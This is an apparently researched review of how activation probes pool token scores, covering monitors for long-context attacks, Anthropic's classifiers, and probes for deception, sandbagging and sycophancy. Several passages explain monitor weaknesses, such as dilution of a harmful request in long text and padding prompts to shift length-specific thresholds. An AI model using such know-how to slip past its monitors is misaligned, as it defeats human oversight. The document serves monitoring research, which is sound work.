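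Kramár and colleagues almost certainly describe the error the wrong way round when they say they replaced attention's softmax weights with a maximum because the weights suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts". They use "overtriggering" to mean flagging harmless texts, but attention flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts and missed 87.88% of the attacks. In a second set of results, with a stricter threshold, it missed 92.21% of attacks and again had no false positives. The same passage also says that a maximum prevents dilution, and dilution causes misses. However, Kramár and colleagues kept the sentence in a later version of the paper.

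The moving average and MultiMax instead produce too many false positives on long texts, because their maxima grow with length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the moving average smooths only about as much as an average of three tokens. The study's cleanest comparison is between the moving average and the linear mean, because the two probes differ only in how they pool scores after training. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% and raised false positives from 0.5% to 13.55%.

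A low miss rate can be misleading when a rule flags so much harmless code, because it will also flag some attack prompts for reasons unrelated to the attack. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks, but it also flagged 82.14% of the harmless prompts. For the moving average, this effect explains only a small part of the improvement from short to long prompts. If the code had independently triggered the rule in 13.55% of attack prompts, its miss rate would have fallen from 11.37% to about 9.8%, but it fell to 1.73%. The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, and these may have been easier to detect.

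A window limits both errors. Tokens outside it cannot dilute a request inside it, however long the prompt is. Averaging within the window also reduces the growth of the maximum, to about a third if the ten scores are independent and equally weighted. The reduction is smaller in practice because neighbouring scores are correlated and attention can put most of a window's weight on one token. Rolling attention still flagged a slightly higher share of long prompts (1.23%) than of short ones (0.7%).

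Kramár and colleagues' comparison of two scoring rules on the rolling attention design supports this explanation. MultiMax missed fewer long attacks than windows (1.73% versus 3.03%) but flagged more harmless prompts (1.85% versus 1.23%). With 20 heads instead of ten, the false positive rate rose to 6.53% under MultiMax but was 1.0% under windows.

Besides its window, rolling attention differs from the linear probes in having several heads and a small neural network that transforms the hidden states, so the gap between 1.4% and 12.5% in the table is not all due to pooling. Kramár and colleagues also picked this design for further work after seeing the test results, which makes its figures slightly optimistic. Its advantage over the simpler probes is still unlikely to be luck. When Kramár and colleagues resampled the 100 starting points many times, across all nine test sets, rolling attention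 beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of the comparisons and both linear probes in every comparison.

### Smoothing in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers face a related problem because they score a reply while the model is writing it and may stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version, a separate language model that outputs a score at every token. One way to train it is to make every token's score predict the label of the whole exchange. Another is to use the highest score so far as the prediction, which matches actual use because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Training on a maximum can be unstable, so the developers combined the two methods and changed the mixture as training progressed.

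Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer system that adds linear probes on the main model's hidden states. During training, they average the token scores over a sliding window so that one token with an unusually high score cannot cause a false alarm. They compare each window's score with the label of the exchange and give high-scoring windows more weight in the training loss. An exchange may be harmless for several paragraphs before it turns harmful, and this weighting keeps the penalty small for low scores in those early paragraphs.

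For scoring, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which takes less memory. The two smooth independent scores by the same amount when

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{M+1}$$

where $M$ is the window width. A window of 16 tokens therefore corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.12$, far below the 0.5 in the Gemini study.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their method with parts removed and report that the smoothing and the weighted loss were both crucial. In a trial, their complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. But that system also uses a second classifier, which needs more compute, to check whatever the first probe flags, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

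### Training on several windows

He and colleagues (April 2026) modify this sliding-window method. They replace its score-weighted loss with one based on the mean of the eight highest window scores, and add their penalty for uneven window scores in harmless exchanges.

He and colleagues measure the effect with log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lowest rates. Chance is about 2% on this measure, compared with 50% on ordinary AUROC. The table shows their results on biology conversations.

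| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-weighted windows | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Score-weighted windows with penalty | 68.99% | 63.20% | 72.81% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

Most of the gain comes from using the eight highest windows. Training on 16 windows did worse than training on eight, presumably because the additional windows often contain nothing harmful. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too tended to reduce performance, since evidence of harm can be in several separate places. In chemistry, the two changes together added only 1.7 to 2.8 points. Even in biology, ordinary AUROC hardly changed, rising from 97.40% to 98.21% for Llama, so the improvement is mainly at the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs.

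These results are weaker evidence about pooling at scoring time than they seem, because He and colleagues use the eight-window rule only in training. They score with a moving average for both the old and the new probe, so the gain comes from the new probe's better direction.

Their test of the moving average itself is more relevant to long texts. Performance fell for both probes each time $\alpha$ increased, from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This suggests that the moving average in the Gemini study had too short a memory, and that a smaller $\alpha$ might have produced far fewer false positives. The two studies used different models and tasks, so only a test on long prompts could settle this. A longer memory would also make a very short harmful phrase easier to miss, because three consecutive high tokens get 87.5% of the weight at $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 27% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

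The benefit of the new method seems to depend on length, but the evidence is weak. The biology and chemistry exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. On six more general test sets, with about 300 tokens per text, the new method's average log-space AUROC was 0.6 to 2.9 points below the plain mean's for all three models. He et al. suggest two reasons, shorter texts and less precise labels. Even on the longer texts, the mean slightly outperformed the new method for Qwen and Gemma on one of the two biology test sets.

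Long, harmless conversations between experts are still hard to classify correctly. When technical terms appear throughout a text, many windows score high, so requiring several high-scoring windows does not help. For instance, most of the probes wrongly flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These experiments did not include texts close to 900,000 tokens long.

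### What a threshold means at another length

With a maximum, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises with length. If every stretch of text is an independent chance of a false alarm, a rate of $f$ at one length becomes

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

in a text $k$ times as long.

False positive rates in the Gemini study grew more slowly than the formula predicts. Even if the short harmless prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, the long ones would have been about 90 times as long, and the formula would predict a rise in the moving average's rate from 1.01% to 60%. It rose to 13.55%, which corresponds to $k \approx 14$. MultiMax's rate rose from 0.3% to 7.76%, which corresponds to $k \approx 27$. False alarms probably cluster in certain repositories, such as those with a lot of security code, while most repositories set off none. Developers therefore can't calculate a long-text threshold from the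 short-text rate and have to measure it on long harmless texts.

With mean pooling, an attack is harder to catch at the same threshold as texts get longer, because the surrounding tokens dilute its score. The mean for a long harmless prompt is close to the typical score for its kind of text. The same threshold can therefore flag almost no harmless prompts of one kind but almost every long example of another kind whose typical score is above it.

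### Would different thresholds or longer training texts be enough?

One alternative to a new pooling rule is to keep the old one and use a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Kramár and colleagues did not test this, but their appendix gives an indication. They repeated the selection with one-fifth of the weight on missed attacks, which led to stricter thresholds:

| Probe | False positives, long | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, short |
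|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 13.55% → 4.19% | 1.73% → 4.76% | 11.37% → 18.10% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% → 3.33% | 0.4% → 3.90% | 15.31% → 16.71% |
| Rolling attention | 1.23% → 0.37% | 3.03% → 9.96% | 8.58% → 16.71% |

(The new weights may also have changed which of the 100 starting points won, so the threshold isn't necessarily the only difference.)

For the moving average, the stricter setting removed more than two-thirds of the false positives on long prompts and missed only seven more of the 231 attacks. It worsened results mostly on short prompts, where it wasn't needed. Using the stricter setting for long prompts and the original one for short prompts would avoid that problem and reduce weighted error on long inputs from 12.5% to 4.2% for the moving average and from 7.1% to 3.4% for MultiMax. Both error rates would still be well above the 1.4% for rolling attention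 with a single threshold, although an even stricter setting might narrow the gap.

Changing the threshold can't fix mean pooling on very long texts, because dilution makes the mean worse at ranking texts with the signal above texts without it. If token scores are independent, 20 tokens that score four standard deviations above the rest give the mean an AUROC of 0.66 in a 20,000-token text, but only 0.52 in a 900,000-token text. Ordinary attention flagged no harmless long prompts, so its threshold could have been lower, but without an AUROC for long prompts we can't tell how many attacks a lower threshold would have caught.

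Length-specific thresholds have practical drawbacks. If the threshold for the maximum token score rises with length, a user can raise it by padding a prompt with harmless text. If a monitor acts during generation and its thresholds are set for a 1% false positive rate at each length separately, it would flag more than 1% of harmless texts overall, because each text passes through many lengths and can cross the threshold at any of them.

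The other alternative is to train on long inputs, which lets attention learn the large difference in weights that long prompts require. This reduced the attention probe's missed attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. Rolling attention did about as well, missing 3.03%. The difference is about four attacks, and judging by the percentages, the researchers appear to have tested the two probes on slightly different sets of prompts. Training on long inputs would help the linear mean much less, because its weights are fixed at $1/n$ and training can change only the direction.

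However, training on long inputs cost 22 times as much for a similar result. The hidden states did not fit into the processors' memory, so the researchers had to move data in and out throughout training. The extra cost may be justified if the evidence is spread across a long text and no ten-token window contains enough of it.

A compromise would be to train on short texts but validate on long ones. This would take less compute than training on long texts, because the long texts would only need to be scored, and it would help in choosing both the threshold and the best of the 100 starting points. Kramár and colleagues found that the best starting point on the test data was often much better than the one they selected using short validation prompts. They came close to this compromise when they searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly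 rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. They trained the candidate designs on short prompts but included long ones when comparing them. The search found a relative of MultiMax that missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. Long prompts had therefore already been used to help select this design, which Kramár and colleagues present as evidence that a probe trained only on short texts can handle long ones.

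## How does the make-up of a text change its score?

Two texts of the same length can get different pooled scores because they differ in composition, meaning the share of tokens of each kind. For example, one reply may be mostly code and another mostly prose, and code may score lower than prose along a direction for reasons unrelated to the property the direction is meant to measure. A difference in composition can therefore hide a real difference in that property, or even make it appear reversed.

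### Splitting the mean by kind of token

Suppose that every token in the scoring mask belongs to exactly one kind, such as prose, code or quotation. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens of kind $k$, and $m_k$ their mean score. The mean over the whole text is then

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k p_k m_k$$

Take two made-up texts:

| | Share of prose | Mean score of prose | Share of code | Mean score of code | Overall mean |
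|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 80% | 1.0 | 20% | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Text B | 20% | 1.3 | 80% | −0.7 | −0.30 |

Text B scores 0.3 higher than text A in both prose and code, but its overall mean is 0.9 lower because most of its tokens are code. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If both texts were half prose and half code, A would score 0 and B would score 0.3.

The difference between the two means splits into a part due to the shares and a part due to the scores within each kind:

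$$\bar{s}^B - \bar{s}^A = \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k^B - p_k^A)\,\frac{m_k^A + m_k^B}{2}}_{\text{shares}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (m_k^B - m_k^A)\,\frac{p_k^A + p_k^B}{2}}_{\text{scores}}$$

In the example, the shares contribute $-0.6 \times 1.15 + 0.6 \times (-0.85) = -1.20$ and the scores contribute $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, for a total of −0.90. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

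Adding a constant to every token score leaves both parts unchanged, because the differences in shares add up to zero, but it changes how much each kind contributes to the shares part. Prose contributes −0.69 and code −0.51 here. If every score were 1 higher, they would contribute −1.29 and +0.09, so only their total has a clear meaning. The size of each part also depends on how finely researchers divide the tokens. Separating prose into paragraphs, lists and headings can move some of the difference from the scores part to the shares part.

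This formula applies only to the mean. A text's maximum is the highest maximum among its kinds of content, so a single line of a high-scoring kind can determine it. The last-token score depends on how the text ends. In text A, it would be about 1.0 if the text ended in prose and about −1.0 if it ended in code.

### An experiment on answer format

An experiment from September 2026 tested how answer format affects two scoring masks, following up a puzzling result. Logistic regression probes fitted on role-playing dialogues to separate deceptive from honest replies had given reversed rankings on examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across five models. The role-playing replies were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers with reasoning and XML-style tags, so averaging over the whole reply might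 have made the probes sensitive to format.

To test this, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging response with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer originally chosen. One probe used the mean over the whole response, and another used the mean over its final four tokens. The experimenter chose the four-token window using only Llama-3.1-8B, then applied the same procedure unchanged to Llama-3.2-3B. The test covered 912 responses, each in its original and rewritten forms.

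| Scoring mask | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later corrected an error in how the code had split some training replies, which changed the difference to 0.395.

The template removed most of the information in the whole-response score, even though it raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428. An AUROC of 0.221 is far from chance, and reversing the sign of the score would turn it into 0.779. The score with the template still ranks texts in the wrong direction, and reversing its sign would give only 0.572. The template also moved the four-token score from slightly better than chance to somewhat worse than chance.

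All templated responses have nearly the same make-up under either mask. If the chosen answer is a single letter, the final four tokens are probably "answer", "is", the letter and a full stop. Any remaining separation between the classes must therefore come mainly from the chosen answer and the prompt's influence.

The experiment doesn't show that format caused the original reversal. The template removed the reasoning along with the tags, and the labels were based on that reasoning. In the exploratory tests, removing only the tags barely helped. The template also shortened the responses, and the pipeline scaled each pooled state to unit norm, which can make a score depend on response length.

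It is also unclear how far the result generalises. The experiment used only one template, which always put the answer near the end. The clear effects were all in Llama models, while in the exploratory tests on Gemma 2 9B the template hardly changed the AUROC for the whole response. Each mask had its own fitted direction, so the difference between the two rows of the table combines the effects of the mask and the direction. The interval was calculated with these directions held fixed, so it leaves out variation from refitting them. The responses came from an existing dataset, so Llama-3.2-3B was processing text it had not generated.

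The subject of the questions may also affect the scores. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones were to general-knowledge questions. Scoring each example only by which question set it came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. The two opposite changes also appeared within each question set, but one set had only 21 deceptive examples and the other only 29 honest ones.

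### Which tokens carry the score?

How a text's make-up changes its score depends on where in the text the high token scores are, and these are not always on the words a reader would expect. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of personality traits. This network rebuilds each hidden state from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. A feature's activation is similar to a token score, except that it is zero at most tokens.

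For each of the Big Five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with opposite reactions. For example, someone with a deadline either organises the work carefully or puts it off. They took each feature's maximum activation over a sentence and kept the features that were active much more often for one type of reaction than for the other. Then, for one feature per trait, they listed the three tokens with the highest activations in each sentence that showed the trait.

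For conscientiousness, 86% of the tokens on the list were full stops. A full stop was among the top tokens in 346 of the 347 sentences where the feature was active. The features for the other four traits responded to a mixture of trait words and function words or punctuation. The most frequent token for both agreeableness and neuroticism was "and", followed by "gently" for agreeableness and "feel" for neuroticism.

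The conscientiousness feature responds to more than the presence of a full stop. In a paraphrased version of the data, it was active in 349 of the 500 conscientious sentences but only 20 of the 500 careless ones, although both kinds end with a full stop. The full stop's hidden state evidently carries information about the sentence before it.

A text's mean score can depend on its writing style. Suppose a feature activates at 3 on every full stop and at zero elsewhere. A text with ten-token sentences then has a mean of 0.30, while an equally conscientious text with 30-token sentences has a mean of 0.10. The maximum is 3 for both. An ordinary direction gives every token a score, so its signal is probably less concentrated on a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues also examined only one feature per trait, so the 86% figure may not apply to other ways of measuring conscientiousness.

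In other cases, a single content word matters most. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, an attention probe gave 38% of its weight to the word in a sycophantic reply that repeated the user's false answer. The replies printed in the paper have 11 to 14 tokens, so equal weights would give each token 7% to 9%.

In the same paper's deception pairs, only the system prompt differs and the mask covers identical words, so composition contributes nothing to the difference in mean scores. Any difference must come from the scores within each kind of token. On facts held out from fitting, three of the five probes separated the two versions perfectly.

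The mean-difference direction with mean pooling also did very well on the separate test set with identical replies (0.992), but reached only 0.654 on the one where the replies differed. It was much better at detecting a deceptive context than a deceptive reply, which makes sense because Bajwa and Poesio fitted it on differences in context.

Their sycophancy data is harder to interpret because the wording differs between the classes. A sycophantic reply always repeats the user's claim, which an honest reply does only when the user is right. Such agreement makes up 29% of the honest training examples. Consider a probe that detects only whether the reply repeats the claim. It would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of honest replies that contradict the user and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of

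$$0.71 + \frac{0.29}{2} = 0.855$$

The five probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out examples of the original kind, so they must have used more than repetition there. On the arithmetic test they reached only 0.80 to 0.88. If that test has a similar share of honest agreement, repetition alone could account for most of the result. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. Comparing sycophantic replies only with honest agreement would show whether the probes rely on it.

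### Could content explain the gap between coding and therapy?

Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, while therapy-like conversations moved away from it. But coding replies contain code and technical explanations, and replies to distressed users contain reassurance and advice, so some of the gap could come from this difference in content rather than from a change in the model's character.

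Lu and colleagues identified persona components, the main directions along which their role vectors vary. Across 18,777 assistant responses from real chats, these components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in hidden states, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation likely contains information about the content and syntax of the response.

So content could account for much of the gap, but we can't conclude that it accounts for two-thirds or more. Variation outside the persona components affects the score only to the extent that the axis also points outside them. The axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component, so up to half of its squared length could lie in other directions, some of which may be outside the persona components. Variation inside the components also doesn't have to reflect persona. The model was presumably acting as an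 ordinary assistant in most of the real chats, so much of the variation along these components probably came from tone, task and subject.

The fitting data controls for subject better than for style. Default and role-playing responses answered the same questions, but a model playing a bard writes different prose from one acting as itself, probably with fewer lists and headings. The mean difference can include these differences in style. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma strongly away from the Assistant end of the axis, the models began to write mystical, poetic prose, which suggests that character and style are hard to separate along it.

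They report no control for the mix of tokens in the conversations, so any code in a reply counts towards its mean. They used three different models as the simulated user and had a person inspect the transcripts, but these steps address other problems, such as the habits of one simulated user or unnatural conversations.

Even so, the share of code is unlikely to explain the whole gap between coding and therapy conversations. If 40% of the tokens in coding replies were code, therapy replies had none, and prose scored the same in both, code would have to outscore prose by 2.5 times that gap to produce all of it. Writing conversations presumably contain very little code, yet they were the most stable of the four types with Llama, and with Qwen their scores stayed above those for therapy and philosophy. With Gemma, they drifted somewhat, which Lu and colleagues attribute to requests for particular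 creative voices.

Subject and tone are more plausible explanations for the differences in score than code. The highest scores followed requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. The lowest followed emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model reflect on itself or describe its experience. Such messages could change the model's character or only the subject of its reply, and the traces alone aren't enough to tell which.

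The link between score and behaviour is some evidence that character is involved. Lu and colleagues found that first-turn scores correlated with later harmful answers. Every role had received the same ten unrelated questions in the first turn, so the questions cannot explain the correlation. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen had consistently complied with unethical requests. After its score returned to the Assistant's range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

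Lu and colleagues also capped the projection, which reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on their capability tests. This is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour. But a technical explanation and a message of comfort can still get different scores on it, even when the model is in the same character.

### Ways to control for composition

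Several methods can reduce the effect of composition, but each can also remove real signal. The table applies them to texts A and B.

| Method | Text A | Text B | Real signal it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.60 | −0.30 | None |
| Equal shares of prose and code | 0 | 0.30 | A choice of format that expresses the property |
| Subtracting 1.1 from prose and −0.9 from code | −0.10 | 0.20 | Anything that coincides with kind of token in the reference texts |
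| Prose only | 1.0 | 1.3 | Anything that appears in the code |
| Same text in two contexts | Needs a second run | Needs a second run | Anything the wording itself expresses |

Standardising the shares means calculating $\sum_k p_k^* m_k$ with the same reference shares $p_k^*$ for every text. This compares the texts as if they had the same composition. But sometimes composition is part of the property being measured. If a model stops answering in numbered steps and starts writing dialogue, that may be the change in character a researcher wants to detect.

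The choice of reference shares can also determine which text scores higher. If text B's code had scored −1.2 instead of −0.7, B would score 0.3 higher than A in prose and 0.2 lower in code. With equal shares of prose and code, B would be ahead by 0.05, but with 80% code it would be behind by 0.10. In a case like this, separate scores for prose and code are more informative than any single number.

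Standardising also adds noise when a text has few tokens of one kind. Take a text with 980 prose tokens and 20 code tokens, whose scores are independent with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The plain mean has a standard error of $0.032\sigma$. With equal shares, the 20 code tokens get half the weight, and the standard error rises to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,\sigma^2}{980} + \frac{0.25\,\sigma^2}{20}} \approx 0.113\sigma$$

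If a therapy conversation contains no code at all, there is no code score to standardise.

Subtracting a baseline avoids this. Researchers calculate the average score $b_k$ of each kind of token in a collection of reference texts, then replace every token score $s_t$ with $s_t - b_k$ before pooling. This works even if a text lacks one of the kinds, and it works with the maximum as well as the mean. But if the code baseline comes from coding conversations and the prose baseline from therapy conversations, subtracting them would also remove any real difference in the model's character between the two settings. It is safer to estimate the gap between code and prose from replies that contain both.

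Very narrow kinds of token are risky too. Subtracting a separate baseline for every word in the vocabulary would remove the average contribution of words such as "gently" and "empathy", which help show that a text is agreeable. But subtracting a baseline for full stops would do little harm when scoring conscientiousness, because the difference between conscientious and careless sentences would remain.

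Restricting the mask is simpler but can be more damaging. Leaving out punctuation would have removed most of the strongest activations of the conscientiousness feature. Scoring only the prose would miss a model that behaves well in its explanations but inserts a flaw into its code. A restricted mask also controls only for the tokens it leaves out, so a prose-only mask still mixes lists, headings and paragraphs.

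Scoring the same text in two contexts gives the tightest control over composition, because every token is the same. But subtracting one score from the other also cancels whatever the words convey on their own. An insult may be equally toxic after a friendly prompt and a hostile one, so the difference in scores could be close to zero even though the text is plainly toxic. The text may also be unnatural in one of the contexts, which can affect the hidden states.

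For the Assistant Axis, researchers could append the same neutral passage, such as an explanation of how tides work, to a coding conversation and a therapy conversation, and score only that passage. A lower score after the therapy conversation could not come from the passage's wording, though it could still come from the subject of the earlier messages. To check this, they could add a third conversation about the same emotional problems in which the model clearly stays in its usual character. If the passage scored just as low there, the subject would be the more likely cause.

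## Which pooling rule separates texts best in head-to-head tests?

On texts of ordinary length, no pooling rule is best for every property. The mean does well when the evidence is spread through a text, and the last token does well when the evidence comes at the end. The maximum token score didn't come first in either of the two studies below that tested it.

The comparisons follow three designs. In a fixed-direction test, researchers fit one direction and score the same texts under several rules. Only the scoring changes, but the test favours whichever rule resembles the one used for fitting. In a refitted test, each rule gets a direction of its own. That is fairer to the rules, but a difference in results can then come from the direction as well as the rule. In a trained-weight test, such as one of attention pooling, training also determines how much each token counts, which adds parameters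 and therefore requires more examples. (Switching from the mean to the moving average in the Gemini study was a fixed-direction test, on much longer inputs.)

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on Llama 3.3 70B, using hidden states from layer 31 of 80. They trained a separate probe for each rule on about 8,000 synthetic texts, two-thirds of them around 50 words or shorter. For the attention rule, they also trained the pooling weights. They then tested the probes on six datasets of other kinds, including real chats and medical transcripts.

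Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed only slightly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95. On the test data it averaged 0.916, and softmax scored slightly higher. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means were weaker overall, but they nearly matched the best rules on MTS Dialog, a dataset of conversations between doctors and patients.

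McKenzie and colleagues explain this order by arguing that stakes can depend on every token and that only the three leading rules take every token into account. But the last token's hidden state can also draw on the whole conversation, so the three leading rules differ from the others in including every token's score in the total. For MTS Dialog, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes may depend on specific words.

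Softmax and the mean may also be almost the same rule here. At the study's temperature of 5, if scores within a text have a standard deviation of 2, a token that scores one standard deviation above another gets only $e^{2/5} \approx 1.5$ times the other's weight. If so, softmax's good result is mostly further evidence that the mean works well.

The MTS Dialog exception is based on few texts, 274 in the development set and 86 in the test set. With 43 texts per class, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. The study's error bars reflect only the variation across three training runs per probe, so the near-tie on this dataset could be partly luck.

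In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on about 3,000 of the same synthetic texts and tested on 2,984 real conversations. The mean again beat the last token by 0.05 to 0.09 AUROC with both fitting methods.

But averaging loses its advantage at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two mean-pooled probes caught 5.1% and 2.3% of high-stakes conversations, the two last-token probes caught 5.5% and 2.5%, and the attention probe caught 7.3%. Each threshold depends on about 15 low-stakes conversations, so these differences mean little, but all five probes would be nearly useless for monitoring that can tolerate few false alarms.

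Scores also differ far more between the two studies than between rules within either study. On these conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with the approximately 0.96 they report for the original 70B probe. They attribute the gap to model size, but McKenzie and colleagues' own attention probe on the same 8B model still averaged 0.887 across the six datasets. The smaller training set, the different scoring mask and the choice of layer may all have contributed. Pooling rules can therefore be usefully compared only within a study, not by comparing the mean's AUROC in one study with the last token's in another.

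### The maximum

Sadeghi and Becker ran the clearest test of the maximum token score, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted on 2,944 answers and tested on about as many. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, cut after 120 words, and fitted on half of them. They pooled scores only over the tokens in the answer or review, excluding special tokens.

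Their directions belong to a family that runs between the two standard ways of fitting:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a small one adjusts more strongly for the spread within each class. For each rule, they chose the best $\lambda$ on one set of held-out texts and measured the AUROC on another. The last-token and maximum columns below both use directions fitted to last-token states, so comparing them is in effect a fixed-direction test. For the mean, they refitted the directions to averaged states.

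| Property | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

The maximum was worse than the last token in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10, and every difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For truthfulness in Gemma, the share of pairs in which a false answer outscored a true one more than quadrupled, from 3.1% to 13.2%.

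Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction fitted at the last token did not transfer to scoring every token. They caution that a direction fitted to all the tokens might have done better under the maximum, but they did not fit one. The result is a good reason not to score texts by their maximum projection onto a last-token direction, but it is much weaker evidence against the maximum itself.

Max pooling appears to do best in one study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, by Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, tested whether probes could recognise sentences about environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news articles. It used 2,000 sentences per topic and four models, and refitted the probe for each pooling rule. Max pooling gave the highest accuracy for social and governance sentences (92.2% and 86.4%), while the last token gave the highest for environmental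 sentences (95.1%).

But their max pooling takes the largest value of each entry of the hidden states, not the maximum token score. Their probe also combines scores from 31 to 59 layers. The study didn't test pooling by maximum token score, so its results don't contradict that rule's losses in the table above.

The differences between its rules are also small. The environmental result for the last token came from Qwen 3 8B, where max pooling reached 95.0%, a difference of about two sentences in 2,000. Max pooling was slightly ahead on the same task for Llama and the larger Qwen model. For governance, the best max-pooled probe was 0.4 points ahead of the last-token probe on the same model, and the 95% intervals extend about 1.5 points on either side. Only the social sentences show a consistent order, with max pooling first, the mean second and the last token third in all four models. The gap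 between first and third was 0.7 to 1.9 points. Hazenoot and colleagues report paired tests of their probes against other methods, but not of one pooling rule against another.

### Last token or mean?

Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean was slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness in all three models, and the difference was significant in two. For sentiment, the mean was slightly better in all three, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these differences remained significant after correction. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm here because sentiment is spread over a whole review. The last token still did very well on the reviews, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, even though they were cut after 120 words, which can be mid-sentence.

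Bajwa and Poesio compare the two rules most widely, testing three behaviours with the same model and procedure. The table shows the AUROCs on data that differed from the fitting data. Deception has two test sets, one in which honest and deceptive replies have the same wording and one in which their wording differs.

| Fitting method and rule | Deception, identical replies | Deception, different replies | High stakes | Sycophancy |
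|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Mean difference, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The mean was better for high-stakes conversations with both fitting methods, and the last token was better for sycophancy. The sycophancy result is more convincing because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for each behaviour by the cross-validated AUROC of a mean-pooled probe, which slightly favoured the mean. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best last-token probe caught 20% of sycophantic replies, compared with 1.8% for the mean-pooled probe fitted in the same way. Each threshold depends on only five honest replies, but the difference is large.

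For deception, averaging the token scores clearly beat using the last token's score only when the direction was fitted with logistic regression. Averaging was then about 0.15 ahead on both test sets. When the direction was fitted with the mean difference, averaging was 0.03 ahead on one test set and 0.015 behind on the other.

The way the deception data was built may explain part of this. Every training reply had its last five words removed, so that it could still end truthfully or deceptively. The last-token probes were therefore fitted on words from the middle of a sentence, such as "as", but in both test sets they scored the last token of a finished reply. The mean difference still scored 0.959 on the identical replies, about the same as on held-out training data. Logistic regression fell from 0.996 to 0.818, perhaps because it had relied on finer details of the mid-sentence states.

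Last-token scores also seem to depend more on the prompt's wording than mean scores do. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a fixed prompt, which usually asked whether the text discussed the topic and ended with words such as "Final answer:", so the last token came just before the model would have replied. They tried seven versions of the governance prompt on three models. Across versions, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points for the last token but by only 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean. Both ranges include the bare sentence with no question. In this study, changing the prompt could affect accuracy more than changing the pooling rule.

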